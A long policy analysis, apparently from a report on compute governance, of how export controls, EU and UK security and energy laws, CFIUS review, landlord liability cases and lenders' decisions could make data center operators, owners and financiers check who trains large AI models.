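Before November, the bureau tried to influence data centers mainly through the companies that sell to them. In its May 2025 guidance on preventing diversion, it told chip sellers to seek a written attestation from the receiving data center and to examine sites above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 7,800 H100s, roughly ten times the new threshold. The guidance focused on buildings that are hard to hide because of their size, whereas the November rule covers individual customers using a small part of a building.

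The guidance was advisory, so ignoring it did not automatically break the law. But if the chips later turned up in China, prosecutors could cite the skipped checks as evidence that the seller had avoided learning the truth. In a separate statement issued at the same time, the bureau warned that chips might require a license if they were used to train a model for a company from an embargoed country and the supplier knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

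The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar approach when it began to allow some chip sales to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips there. The bureau now reviews applications case by case if the seller meets certain conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that applicants must disclose how many of the same chips they have shipped for use in the United States and provide supporting data for their certifications. The buyer must also have KYC procedures meant to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely.

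A US seller therefore has to vouch for customer checks that a data center in China carries out. The seller can ask for documents and promise to stop future shipments, but it can't easily inspect the customer accounts. It also loses a sale if it finds the checks inadequate.

The January and November rules together are hard to reconcile with Egan and Heim's point that a provider can cut off rented access but nobody can recall an exported chip. The United States has since opened a route for selling some chips to China while tightening the rules for renting chips to Chinese companies elsewhere. Both routes need a license, so the bureau could favor renting, the safer route, through its licensing decisions, but the rules alone don't favor it.

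The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever will use them, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A US hyperscaler can therefore equip its Malaysian data center more easily than a Malaysian cloud company can. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so the hyperscaler apparently still needs a license to provide significant computing to a Chinese company.

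### The campus in the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and agreed on customer checks specific to that site. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate the data centers. According to official statements, the computing would be reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to control access. The Emirates also committed to protect US technology from diversion.

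The governments did not publish detailed terms, such as which documents a customer must provide, how often an operator must repeat the checks, or who audits them. The structure is still more demanding than an ordinary lease, because the United States controls the supply of chips and can approve them in batches, withholding the next one if the operator fails to comply. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, the total is 175 times the November 2026 threshold.

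A government could use the same bargaining power to ask for safety commitments. But the public terms concern who may use the campus and whether the chips stay there, so under them an approved American developer could train any lawful model.

### Proposals aimed directly at cloud companies

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have covered the US data centers that the November rule seems to miss. It would have required US cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who own them. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks.

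Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. That removed the direct basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so that part could in principle go ahead separately. Because the rule is only a proposal, US cloud providers don't have to carry out its checks.

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority to regulate the use of controlled technology over a network. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but the bill also needs the Senate's approval. Under the November rule, the government has to connect a violation to the supply of a chip or a change in its use. The act would let the government regulate the rental of chips directly, apparently including a foreign company's use of chips in the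 United States. Commerce would still decide which customers, services and amounts of computing need a license.

### How well the checks work

Export enforcement so far has produced more evidence about smuggling than about illegal rentals. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide the chips' destination. The month before, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China. According to the indictment, one company involved presented itself as a real estate business but never sold any real estate.

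A cloud provider's customer checks wouldn't stop such schemes, because the chips never reach the provider. An honest landlord could be more useful, because it can confirm that the buyer has rented space, that the equipment arrived, and that the hall draws about as much power as the chips should need. If a company claimed to have installed 5,000 H100s but its hall drew only 1 megawatt, most of the chips would be missing, switched off or idle. An exporter could require this confirmation before sending another shipment, and the landlord would not need to know anything about the tenant's models.

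The case of Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to establish a customer's nationality. US officials suspect the Singapore-based company of passing Nvidia chips to China, though this has not been proved. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that chips may have ended up in China. Stan calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese. A data center would have to determine which it is before applying the headquarters test, and a Singapore registration document might not be enough.

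A company can also stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected providers. The rule counts linked data centers together, but a provider cannot see what its customer rents from a competitor. Ten providers could each supply 700 H100s, keep accurate records and see no reason to apply for a license, while the customer used 7,000. A shared reporting system could reveal the total if customers gave their real identities and the law let the government compare the records.

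According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), data from the research firm SemiAnalysis indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips evaded earlier controls and reached China. That is about 1,500 times the power of an H100 cluster at the threshold. The firm also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the new rule took effect. If that estimate is right, companies changed their plans well before the February deadline. The estimate doesn't show how much of the business would have helped Chinese military or frontier AI work, or how much will return once companies get licenses.

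Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, supports the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he calls it an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands. Critics have questioned the rule's design and whether the government can enforce it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. The article also asks whether better enforcement of existing controls would have done more than new license requirements.

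The government may be silent partly because publishing evidence of smuggling could expose an investigation, but that doesn't rule out publishing a measure of success, such as the share of chips that inspectors find where the paperwork says they are. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export controls, so foreign governments have a reason to help with inspections.

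Critics also question who wrote the rule. The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau has to interpret the rule and decide the license applications, and unclear drafting would make both harder. But Treasury has relevant experience, because it runs financial sanctions that already make banks trace who owns their customers.

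### What a safety check would have to add

The November rule refers to some of the same dangers as AI safety policy, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but it responds by restricting companies from certain countries. A Chinese developer with excellent safety practices would need a license for remote access to an overseas data center, while an American developer could train a model with those dangerous abilities in the same building without one. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also removes a Biden-era export classification for *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so export law now has fewer rules about the models themselves.

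A safety law could reuse some of these checks, since cloud providers would already be tracing ownership, adding up capacity across linked sites and checking again when a customer's use changed. But the law would have to cover developers of every nationality and data centers inside the United States. That would probably take new legislation, because the current rule depends on exports and foreign transfers. The law would also need a different threshold, because a limit of 760 H100s would cover many universities and ordinary businesses. A threshold based on the total operations in a training run could single out frontier developers.

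Most importantly, someone would have to judge the developer's safety practices. Tracing a parent company doesn't reveal whether a model can help design a weapon or whether its developer tested it properly. If a competent body certified those practices, the cloud provider would only have to check the certificate. The law would have to specify what the provider must do if the certificate expires during a training run, and how the developer can appeal.

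The bureau could try a limited version without waiting for such a law. It decides applications under the November rule case by case, and export licenses often carry conditions. If it could justify the condition on national security or foreign policy grounds, it could require an overseas data center to keep records of large training runs or to verify a developer's safety certificate. Such conditions would bind only projects that need a license.

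## What other legal duties fall on data center operators and owners?

Several laws unrelated to exports already impose duties on data center operators and owners. European security laws require operators to protect their sites and report serious incidents. An EU energy law requires reporting on every large site, US foreign-investment review can impose conditions on a building's buyer that last for years, and criminal law can punish a landlord that knowingly rents to criminals. None of these laws covers how a developer manages the risks of its AI models, but lawmakers could extend some of them to do so. A landlord's duties depend largely on whether a law covers *passive owners*, which collect rent but don't run the building.

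### Security law in the EU and the UK

The EU's main cybersecurity law is a 2022 directive called NIS2, which member countries had to write into their own laws by October 2024. It lists data center providers separately from cloud companies. According to a recital in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, a data center might not be part of any cloud service, so a law covering only cloud companies would miss some sites. The recital also excludes data centers that companies run only for themselves.

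The directive generally applies to medium-sized and larger companies (European Union, 2022), which in practice means those with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and assets above €10 million. These companies must manage the risks to their systems, including physical risks such as intruders and power failures. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours, and usually file a final report within a month. For data centers, a significant incident includes a breach of physical access to the building.

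Under NIS2, managers must approve and oversee the security measures, and they can be liable if the company breaks these rules. At the most important companies, authorities can seek to temporarily ban the chief executive from holding a management role. A compliance officer can't currently cite these penalties when asking for money to check tenants, because NIS2 requires operators to examine their suppliers' security but not their customers' conduct. A data center could comply fully while its tenant trained a dangerous model. The directive helps with AI safety mainly by making it harder for someone to walk in and steal a model.

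NIS2 probably doesn't cover a passive owner. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Data centre service* reproduces the directive's definition of a data center service, which includes housing and operating computer equipment, together with the facilities for power distribution and environmental control. A trust that owned only powered shells in Europe, like the ones Amazon is selling in the United States, would provide little of this, so the duties would fall on the tenant running the equipment.

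The UK is considering a similar law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, calls it the most significant reform of British cybersecurity law in nearly a decade. Its thresholds depend on a data center's electrical capacity, not the company's size. The bill covers data centers with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

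One megawatt of H100 chips is also roughly the threshold in the US export rule on remote access. The 10-megawatt threshold in the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover an AI developer that built its own large site, while NIS2 would not cover that developer as a data center provider. The bill also applies to operators established abroad if they serve the UK, according to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*.

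Operators would have to report an incident within 24 hours and again within 72 hours, as in the EU, and tell affected customers promptly. A UK government factsheet also lists near misses, meaning incidents that could have had a significant impact but didn't, and "any other incidents" with a significant actual or potential impact in the UK. A regulator might try to apply that last, broad category to a serious AI accident, but a landlord could report the accident only if its tenant disclosed it.

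Under the bill, the technology department and the communications regulator, Ofcom, would jointly regulate data centers, according to Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation*. The technology secretary could also order a regulated company to take specific steps against a cyber threat to national security. This power is closer to a power to intervene than anything in a lease, but it concerns attacks on computer systems, not the models that run on them.

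The measure was still a bill on July 20, 2026, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Data Centre Investment in the UK* (2026). Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* predicts final approval later in 2026, followed by secondary legislation and codes of practice. Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026) projects that the measure will take full effect in 2028. The government could use the codes of practice to specify what records operators should keep about their tenants.

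### Energy reports as a register of buildings

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive comes closer to a register of the places where large AI systems could run. It applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 390 H100s. Every year, their operators report each site's location, owner, operator, installed computing power, and electricity and water use to a European database. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

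The directive names owners as well as operators, so a passive owner can't assume the duty belongs to someone else. It also links the owner's name to the site's power capacity, a connection that researchers in the United States have to piece together themselves.

The database has two large gaps as a tool for overseeing AI. First, it doesn't record which tenants use the computers. To fill this gap, lawmakers would have to require more information, such as the name of every tenant taking more than 10 megawatts. Landlords already know these names, though they may know only the name of a cloud company rather than its customers. Second, the public sees only combined figures, because the rules treat data on individual sites as confidential. A regulator could still use the entries for individual sites if the law gave it access.

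NIS2 also has a register, in which the EU's cybersecurity agency lists data center providers with their contact details and the countries they serve. It lists companies, so a provider with 40 buildings appears as one entry. Combining the two registers would show which company is responsible for security at each large site. Neither covers the United States, where most of the largest known AI sites are.

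### Review of foreign buyers

The US government can impose continuing duties on a data center's owner when the buyer is foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell.

According to Compute Law Blog, a data center deal can face a US national security review if a foreign investor gains control of a US business, acquires land near a sensitive military site, or takes a non-controlling stake with certain rights in a business involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) notes that advanced computing and large volumes of sensitive data make a review more likely. Even a minority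 investment by a fund with foreign ties needs checking, according to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*, and a review can add several months to a deal.

In 2022 MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, bought land in Wyoming within a mile of a nuclear missile base and installed computers there to mine cryptocurrency. CFIUS learned about the purchase from a public tip. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove the equipment and sell the land. The government didn't need to prove that MineOne had done anything with the computers beyond owning them near the base.

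CFIUS more often approves a deal on conditions, which the buyer accepts in a *mitigation agreement*. For a data center, the agreement might bar the foreign investor from accessing tenants' halls or records, require a security officer approved by the government, and limit which equipment suppliers the owner may use. Agencies monitor compliance through regular reports, site visits and outside auditors paid by the company. Security agreements for undersea cables work much the same way.

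Companies can be fined heavily for breaking an agreement with CFIUS. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaching an agreement from its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had reported some incidents late. The maximum penalty has since risen. But the government has become less willing to supervise companies indefinitely. In February 2025 President Trump directed that mitigation agreements should generally consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date. A duty to check every new tenant for the life of a building would go against that policy.

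### Did CFIUS review the Aligned purchase?

The purchase of Aligned looks like a deal that CFIUS would examine, because the buyers included MGX of Abu Dhabi and other state-backed investors. When the buyers announced the deal, Kirkland & Ellis (2025) described it as "subject to regulatory approvals", without naming the regulators. The statement from Aligned Data Centers announcing that the deal had closed doesn't mention CFIUS or any conditions.

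There appears to be no public record of a CFIUS review involving Aligned. One could still have taken place, because the law keeps CFIUS filings confidential and the parties can choose not to disclose them. Aligned may have accepted detailed conditions on who can enter its buildings, or none at all. Its tenants might know, but a researcher can't find out whether this major landlord has security duties to the government.

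The treatment of Gulf investors is also a political dispute. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats that doesn't discuss Aligned, describes MGX as owned and controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. It also criticizes a pilot program that the Treasury announced in May 2025, after lobbying by the Emirates, to speed up reviews for investors that CFIUS already knows. The report presents the program as one of at least ten decisions that benefited the Emirates after Emirati investors put money into a Trump family company. Whatever the reason for the program, a faster review leaves officials less time to negotiate conditions for each data center.

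The process doesn't cover American buyers. Four of the nine large landlords listed earlier, Equinix, QTS, Digital Realty and CyrusOne, have mainly American owners, and they hold 60 percent of the group's active US capacity (3,166 of 5,246 megawatts). Blackstone could buy QTS, and Amazon can sell its buildings to a Blackstone trust, without any agency asking who the tenants are. A foreign company that builds a data center on empty land isn't buying an existing business, so it may also avoid review unless the land is near a sensitive site.

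CFIUS can impose conditions only to address a risk that the foreign investment creates. It could plausibly require a foreign-owned landlord to keep a list of its tenants and report changes, since a hostile owner might let in a spy. It would struggle to justify a condition about how an American tenant tests its models, because the risk from poorly tested models would be the same under an American landlord.

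### When a landlord answers for its tenant's crime

US drug law can make a landlord criminally responsible for what happens in its building. Section 856 of title 21 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to manage or control a place and knowingly let someone else use it to make, store, distribute or use illegal drugs. The section explicitly covers owners, lessees and even *mortgagees*, the lenders whose loans are secured on the property. Congress passed it in 1986 because police found it hard to prosecute the owners of crack houses.

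In *United States of America v. Safehouse* (reproduced on FindLaw), a federal appeals court explained in 2021 what state of mind the law requires. Safehouse, a Philadelphia nonprofit, planned to open a room where people could inject their own drugs under medical supervision. It argued that its purpose was to save lives, but the court held that only the visitors needed to have drug use as their purpose. Safehouse would break the law by deliberately opening the room to people it knew would use drugs there, even if its motives were good.

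The court also said that an owner who doesn't know people are selling drugs in the building commits no crime under this section, and neither does one who knows that trespassers use drugs there but never invited them. But an owner can't lease to a known dealer, even if they need the rent, or ignore obvious drug activity. Other courts have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

A passive owner is therefore liable if it controls the property and knows about the illegal activity there. Most lenders would not be liable under this test, because a bank that only holds a mortgage doesn't manage the building. But a bank that foreclosed and kept a drug dealer as a tenant could be liable.

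A similar law for AI would need an underlying offense. Training a powerful model is legal, so knowing about it doesn't make a landlord liable. If Congress made it a crime to train such a model without a license, it could also forbid landlords to knowingly provide space for unlicensed training. Landlords would only have to check for the license.

### The CyberBunker case

German prosecutors tried to hold the operators of a data center responsible for their customers' crimes. In 2013 a Dutch foundation bought a former NATO bunker in western Germany, where a group of relatives and associates ran servers under the name CyberBunker. They promised to keep customers online "no matter what", except for child pornography and terrorism. Customers gave no names, signed no contracts, and paid over 90 percent of the rent in Bitcoin.

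Police raided the bunker in September 2019, and a court in Trier convicted eight people in 2021 of belonging to a criminal organization. Their sentences ranged from one year, suspended, to five years and nine months. Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (2023), upheld the convictions. But the courts acquitted all eight of aiding 243,786 specific offenses committed on three trading platforms they hosted. Nearly all of those offenses were drug sales on a single marketplace.

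The acquittals depended on what the defendants knew and when. Under German law, a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they intend to help and recognize the crime's essential features. *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* (Safferling 2023) analyzes this as a double intent. The CyberBunker group assumed that most customers were doing something illegal and didn't care what it was. The BGH held that this general suspicion wasn't enough.

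Some of the charges depended on when the defendants learned what they were hosting. The indictment covered one cannabis market's sales up to August 24, 2014, but the group's leader didn't learn what the server was for until August 26. He kept hosting it, but that couldn't make him an accomplice to sales that had already happened. The defendants learned of the largest marketplace only after police had seized a server.

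The charge of belonging to a criminal organization succeeded because it depended on the group's plan rather than on any single sale. The group's business model included continuing to host customers after learning of specific crimes, and helping them hide. This also meant the operators couldn't rely on the legal protection for hosting companies that store other people's data without knowing what it is, because the BGH reserved that protection for neutral services.

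An ordinary landlord uses written contracts, answers the police and sells the same space to everyone, so it is much less exposed to liability than CyberBunker was. Even CyberBunker's operators were not convicted of aiding their customers' crimes, so a landlord with a vague worry about an AI tenant faces almost no risk of conviction on such charges. The ruling also shows that a duty based only on knowledge is weak, because about 80 percent of the complaints sent to CyberBunker went unread and its operators' ignorance helped them in court.

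Commercial pressure from CyberBunker's internet provider worked better than complaints alone. The BGH found that in the few cases where the group shut down a server after repeated complaints, it did so to stop the provider from blocking its addresses or cutting off the whole bunker. A large AI campus with several carriers would be harder to pressure this way.

The trial court confiscated the bunker's land, although it belonged to the Dutch foundation and not to any defendant. German law allows this when an owner was at least grossly careless in letting others use its property for a crime. That is a lower standard than the one for aiding the crime. The BGH didn't decide whether the confiscation was lawful, because the people appealing had no claim to the land. If it was lawful, a passive owner can lose a building without knowing about any particular crime.

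Germany has also made running criminal trading platforms a separate offense, in force since October 2021. A printed version of the bill from the Bundestag also includes "providing server infrastructure" in the offense's heading. Zöller (2021), in *Die Strafbarkeit des Betreibens krimineller Handelsplattformen im Internet*, describes the enacted offense as running the platforms and argues that existing law already covered this conduct.

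### Notices and lists of names

Notifying a supplier that a customer is breaking the law may not be enough to make the supplier liable if it keeps serving that customer. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies had repeatedly told the internet provider Cox which subscribers were illegally downloading music, and Cox kept serving many of them. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the US Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability on March 25, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

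The court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will break the law isn't enough. A lower court had already rejected a separate claim that Cox profited directly from the downloads, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Data center rent likewise doesn't depend on what the tenant's computers do.

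The ruling interprets copyright law, so it doesn't weaken the drug statute or stop Congress from writing a new duty. The majority observed that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrongdoing, it usually says so expressly. Courts are therefore unlikely to create new liability for landlords over what their AI tenants do, and such liability would have to come from a legislature.

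The case also contains a warning about *safe harbors*, rules that protect a company from liability if it takes certain steps. US copyright law offers one to internet providers that adopt a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that providers now have little reason to adopt such a policy, because they face almost no liability without one. A safe harbor for landlords that check their customers would likewise give them little reason to check unless the law also made them liable for not checking.

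Governments name the customers they sanction, so an operator can violate sanctions without knowing what those customers do. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had supplied users of the LockBit ransomware. The United States sanctioned two more Russian hosts that year, Aeza Group in July and Media Land in November. Americans may not do business with a sanctioned company or with one that is at least half owned by sanctioned parties. A US landlord that leased space to Aeza could face a civil penalty even if it had never heard of the sanctions.

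This duty covers passive owners and lenders as well as operators, and they can meet it by checking names and ownership. But sanctioned companies can easily evade the sanctions for a while. The US Treasury found that Aeza's leaders had responded to the sanctions by moving their infrastructure to a British company, Hypercore, which the Treasury then sanctioned as well. The operator of a 100-megawatt AI cluster would find it much harder to reappear under a new name. These sanctions rest on emergency powers against foreign threats, though, so the president couldn't readily use them on an American developer with poor safety practices.

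### Which laws could carry a new duty

The table compares the laws. The penalties are maximums, and where it gives a sum and a percentage, the higher one applies.

| Law | What triggers it | Duty | Penalty | Passive owner covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Providing data center services in the EU, usually as a medium-sized or larger company | Manage security risks and report incidents | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important companies | Probably not |
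| UK bill | 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW for a company's own site | The same, plus near misses | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Probably not |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of installed computing equipment | Report data on the site every year | Set by each country | Yes |
| CFIUS | A foreign purchase or certain smaller foreign investments | Whatever the agreement requires | $5 million or the value of the deal, and possibly a forced sale | Yes, if foreign |
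| US drug-premises law | Knowingly letting others use a place for drug crime | Don't provide the place | 20 years in prison; $2 million for a company | Yes, if it controls the place and knows |
| German law on aiding crime | Intentionally helping a crime whose essential features the helper recognizes | Don't help | Depends on the crime | Only with that knowledge |
| US sanctions | The government lists the customer | Don't deal with it | Twice the value of the deal, or a fixed sum if higher; 20 years in prison if willful | Yes |
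| US copyright law after *Cox* | Encouraging infringement or tailoring a service to it | Don't do either | $150,000 for each work | Rarely |

With modest amendments, the two European security laws and the energy law could include a *customer register*. They already apply to large sites in general, and officials already collect reports under the EU laws. The energy law is the better base for listing buildings and their owners, and the security laws for listing tenants, because protecting a building includes knowing who has equipment in it. Lawmakers would still have to decide who may see the register, because a list of every frontier developer's sites would be valuable to a spy or saboteur, and tenants have contracts that keep their names secret.

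A safety duty fits these laws less well because it would require an operator to protect the public from its customer, while the laws require it to protect its own service. Lawmakers could amend them to require the operator to see a valid safety certificate before switching on a large hall, and existing inspectors and fines could enforce that. The amendment would also have to name the building's owner to cover landlords that lease out building shells.

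The drug-premises law could be a model for the United States, but only after Congress has made some kind of AI development illegal. It would work best with a duty to ask tenants for a license, since otherwise a landlord that asked no questions would face less legal risk than one that did. CFIUS could try out tenant lists and inspection rights at foreign-owned landlords without new legislation, but extending its process to American owners would amount to a new licensing system for data centers. Copyright law and the German law on aiding crime couldn't be the basis for either duty, because they apply after someone has broken the law and give a landlord no reason to find out who its tenants are.

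## Have lenders and investors ever acted as gatekeepers?

Lenders have turned down data center loans because of who the tenant was, and since November 2026 some have made compliance with US export rules a term of the loan. In the best-documented earlier case, the project found other lenders. Older efforts to use financiers as gatekeepers against money laundering, pollution and fraud have had mixed results.

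### The ban on financing an export violation

General Prohibition 10, the export provision that could apply to a landlord who keeps powering illegally obtained chips, also applies to lenders. It forbids anyone to finance, store, transport or otherwise service an item covered by the export rules while knowing that a violation involving the item has occurred or is about to occur. *Knowledge* has the same broad meaning as in the November 2026 rule on remote access, so it includes awareness that a violation is highly probable.

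For years the government rarely used this provision against banks. That changed on October 9, 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced guidance in *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices*. The law firm Paul Weiss believes this was the first formal sign that the bureau might penalize banks directly under the export rules. Foreign banks are exposed too, because jurisdiction depends only on the product, as Gibson Dunn explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Provides More Prescriptive Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2024). A Singaporean bank that lends Singapore dollars to a Malaysian company to buy Nvidia chips could therefore violate General Prohibition 10.

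The bureau advised banks to check customers against its lists of restricted parties, at the start and regularly afterward. Banks should also review past transactions for warning signs, such as a customer's refusal to say who will use the goods. Paul Weiss notes that this refusal alone may be enough to establish knowledge. A bank that finds a warning sign should do no more business with the customer until it has resolved the doubt, for instance by getting a copy of the export license.

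The bureau doesn't expect banks to investigate every shipment. A bank can usually rely on a customer's statement that it follows the rules, unless the bank has reason to think the statement is false. Gibson Dunn points out that banks often don't know what goods a payment covers or who will use them.

The prohibition concerns a particular item, so it clearly covers a loan to buy chips, but less clearly a loan to build the data center that houses them. It also applies only when there is a violation. Until November 2026, a data center in Malaysia could lawfully rent chips to a Chinese company, so a bank that financed such a data center generally had no violation to know about. Banks that refused these loans before then were being cautious about politics or future rules.

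### Lenders that objected to a tenant

In late 2025 a Western bank declined to finance a data center operator in Malaysia because of a link to China. People involved told Bloomberg that the risk of a hostile reaction in the United States was too high. Bloomberg's January 2026 article, reprinted as The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips*, does not name the bank or the operator. At least nine bankers at global lenders had privately expressed similar worries.

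JPMorgan bankers worked for months on a loan of about $300 million to PaleBlueDot AI, a Silicon Valley company that wanted to put Nvidia chips in a Tokyo data center for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. The deal had made little progress by January. In September, PaleBlueDot was seeking about $600 million from private credit investors for a South Korean site to serve the same customer, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

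In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that some investors had also balked at two European deals, a Finnish data center planned by the Singapore-based landlord DayOne and a financing for the Norwegian landlord Green Mountain. TikTok or its parent, ByteDance, was a tenant at the sites. The article, also available on FT中文网 as *Data centre deals attract billions despite geopolitical tensions*, attributes the refusals to concerns about data privacy and unpredictable relations with China.

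Green Mountain still secured a €371 million financing package in 2025, led by Macquarie and joined by the Japanese bank Nomura, the German investment firm Patrizia and the Austrian lender Kommunalkredit. Some people told the newspaper that ByteDance, the tenant, had insisted in 2024 that no US bank or investor take part. A ByteDance spokesperson replied that the company works with US institutions on data center projects. If the first account is right, a tenant with strong credit can veto its landlord's lenders, which is the reverse of lenders acting as gatekeepers.

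The refusal that came closest to being about a tenant's conduct involved the messaging app Telegram. It rents space from the Dutch company Switch Datacenters, which spent more than a year trying to raise new money for a site near Amsterdam. Potential lenders worried about alleged links between Telegram's owner and Russia, but also about how the app moderates content and who uses it. Telegram called the alleged links absurd and said it removes millions of pieces of harmful content a day. The asset manager ESR became more comfortable with a deal partly because Telegram's lease can end within a few years, which would let the landlord replace it.

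One landlord dropped a data center tenant without any lender involved. In March 2025 the Malaysian developer Exsim ended a large data center contract with Aperia Cloud Services, after Singapore charged two Aperia executives with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers containing Nvidia chips. Exsim had financed the building itself and expected to fill it, according to KrASIA's *Asia’s AI data center financing gets complicated*. The charges gave Exsim a public fact to act on, and with no loan to repay, it could better afford to lose a tenant.

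### The deals that went ahead

Other banks lent to similar borrowers during the same period. In 2025 JPMorgan and Citigroup each committed $120.28 million, together less than 9 percent of the total, to a $2.8 billion loan for a Malaysian facility of Bridge Data Centres, which the private equity firm Bain Capital owns. The facility's clients included ByteDance and Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The headline of The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* suggests that the banks' checks fell short. Bridge replaced Megaspeed with another cloud provider in early 2026 and told its lenders in February.

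ByteDance had even less trouble borrowing for itself. It sought $20 billion in 2026, and banks offered more than $30 billion, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. ByteDance settled on $29.6 billion and negotiated an interest rate 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark, down from 0.85 on its previous offshore loan. The smaller margin saves about $50 million a year on a loan this size. The banks had not yet signed when the terms were reported in September.

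Garcia Herrero (2026) reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that fifteen Chinese banks pledged 64 percent of the money. If every other bank had refused, ByteDance would have been about $10.7 billion short, though the strong demand suggests Chinese banks could have covered some of that.

Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated this loan to ByteDance, although JPMorgan's PaleBlueDot deal had stalled partly over a Chinese end user. The purpose of each loan may explain the difference. PaleBlueDot wanted to buy particular chips for a particular user. ByteDance borrowed for general corporate purposes and will repay from its overall income, so its lenders had no single project to inspect.

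### Whether refusal stopped anything

The table gives the latest known outcome for projects that at least one financier refused or delayed.

| Project | Lenders' concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Green Mountain, Norway | ByteDance or TikTok as tenant | Other financiers supplied €371 million |
| DayOne, Finland | ByteDance or TikTok as tenant | Still planned in June 2026 |
| Operator in Malaysia | Link to China | Unknown |
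| PaleBlueDot, Japan | Chinese end user | Unresolved in January 2026 |
| Switch Datacenters, Netherlands | Telegram as tenant | One investor in talks after more than a year |
| Zankore, Indonesia | US export license | $3.1 billion loan signed but not drawn |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | New US export rule | One bank withdrew from a $372 million loan |

After refusals, Green Mountain ended up with different lenders and some of the other projects were delayed, but none of these projects is known to have ended because of a refusal. These cases probably understate the effect, because a project that fails for lack of money is less likely to make the news.

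There is less evidence on cost, because no one has published what these borrowers would have paid the lenders that refused. KrASIA reports that Asian developers pay two to three percentage points more for loans to a holding company than for ordinary project loans, and that the higher rates attract credit funds. If a refusal made a borrower switch from a project loan to a holding-company loan, borrowing $300 million would cost $6 million to $9 million more a year. That might strain a neocloud, but it would be small compared with the income from a busy AI cluster.

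### What changed in November 2026

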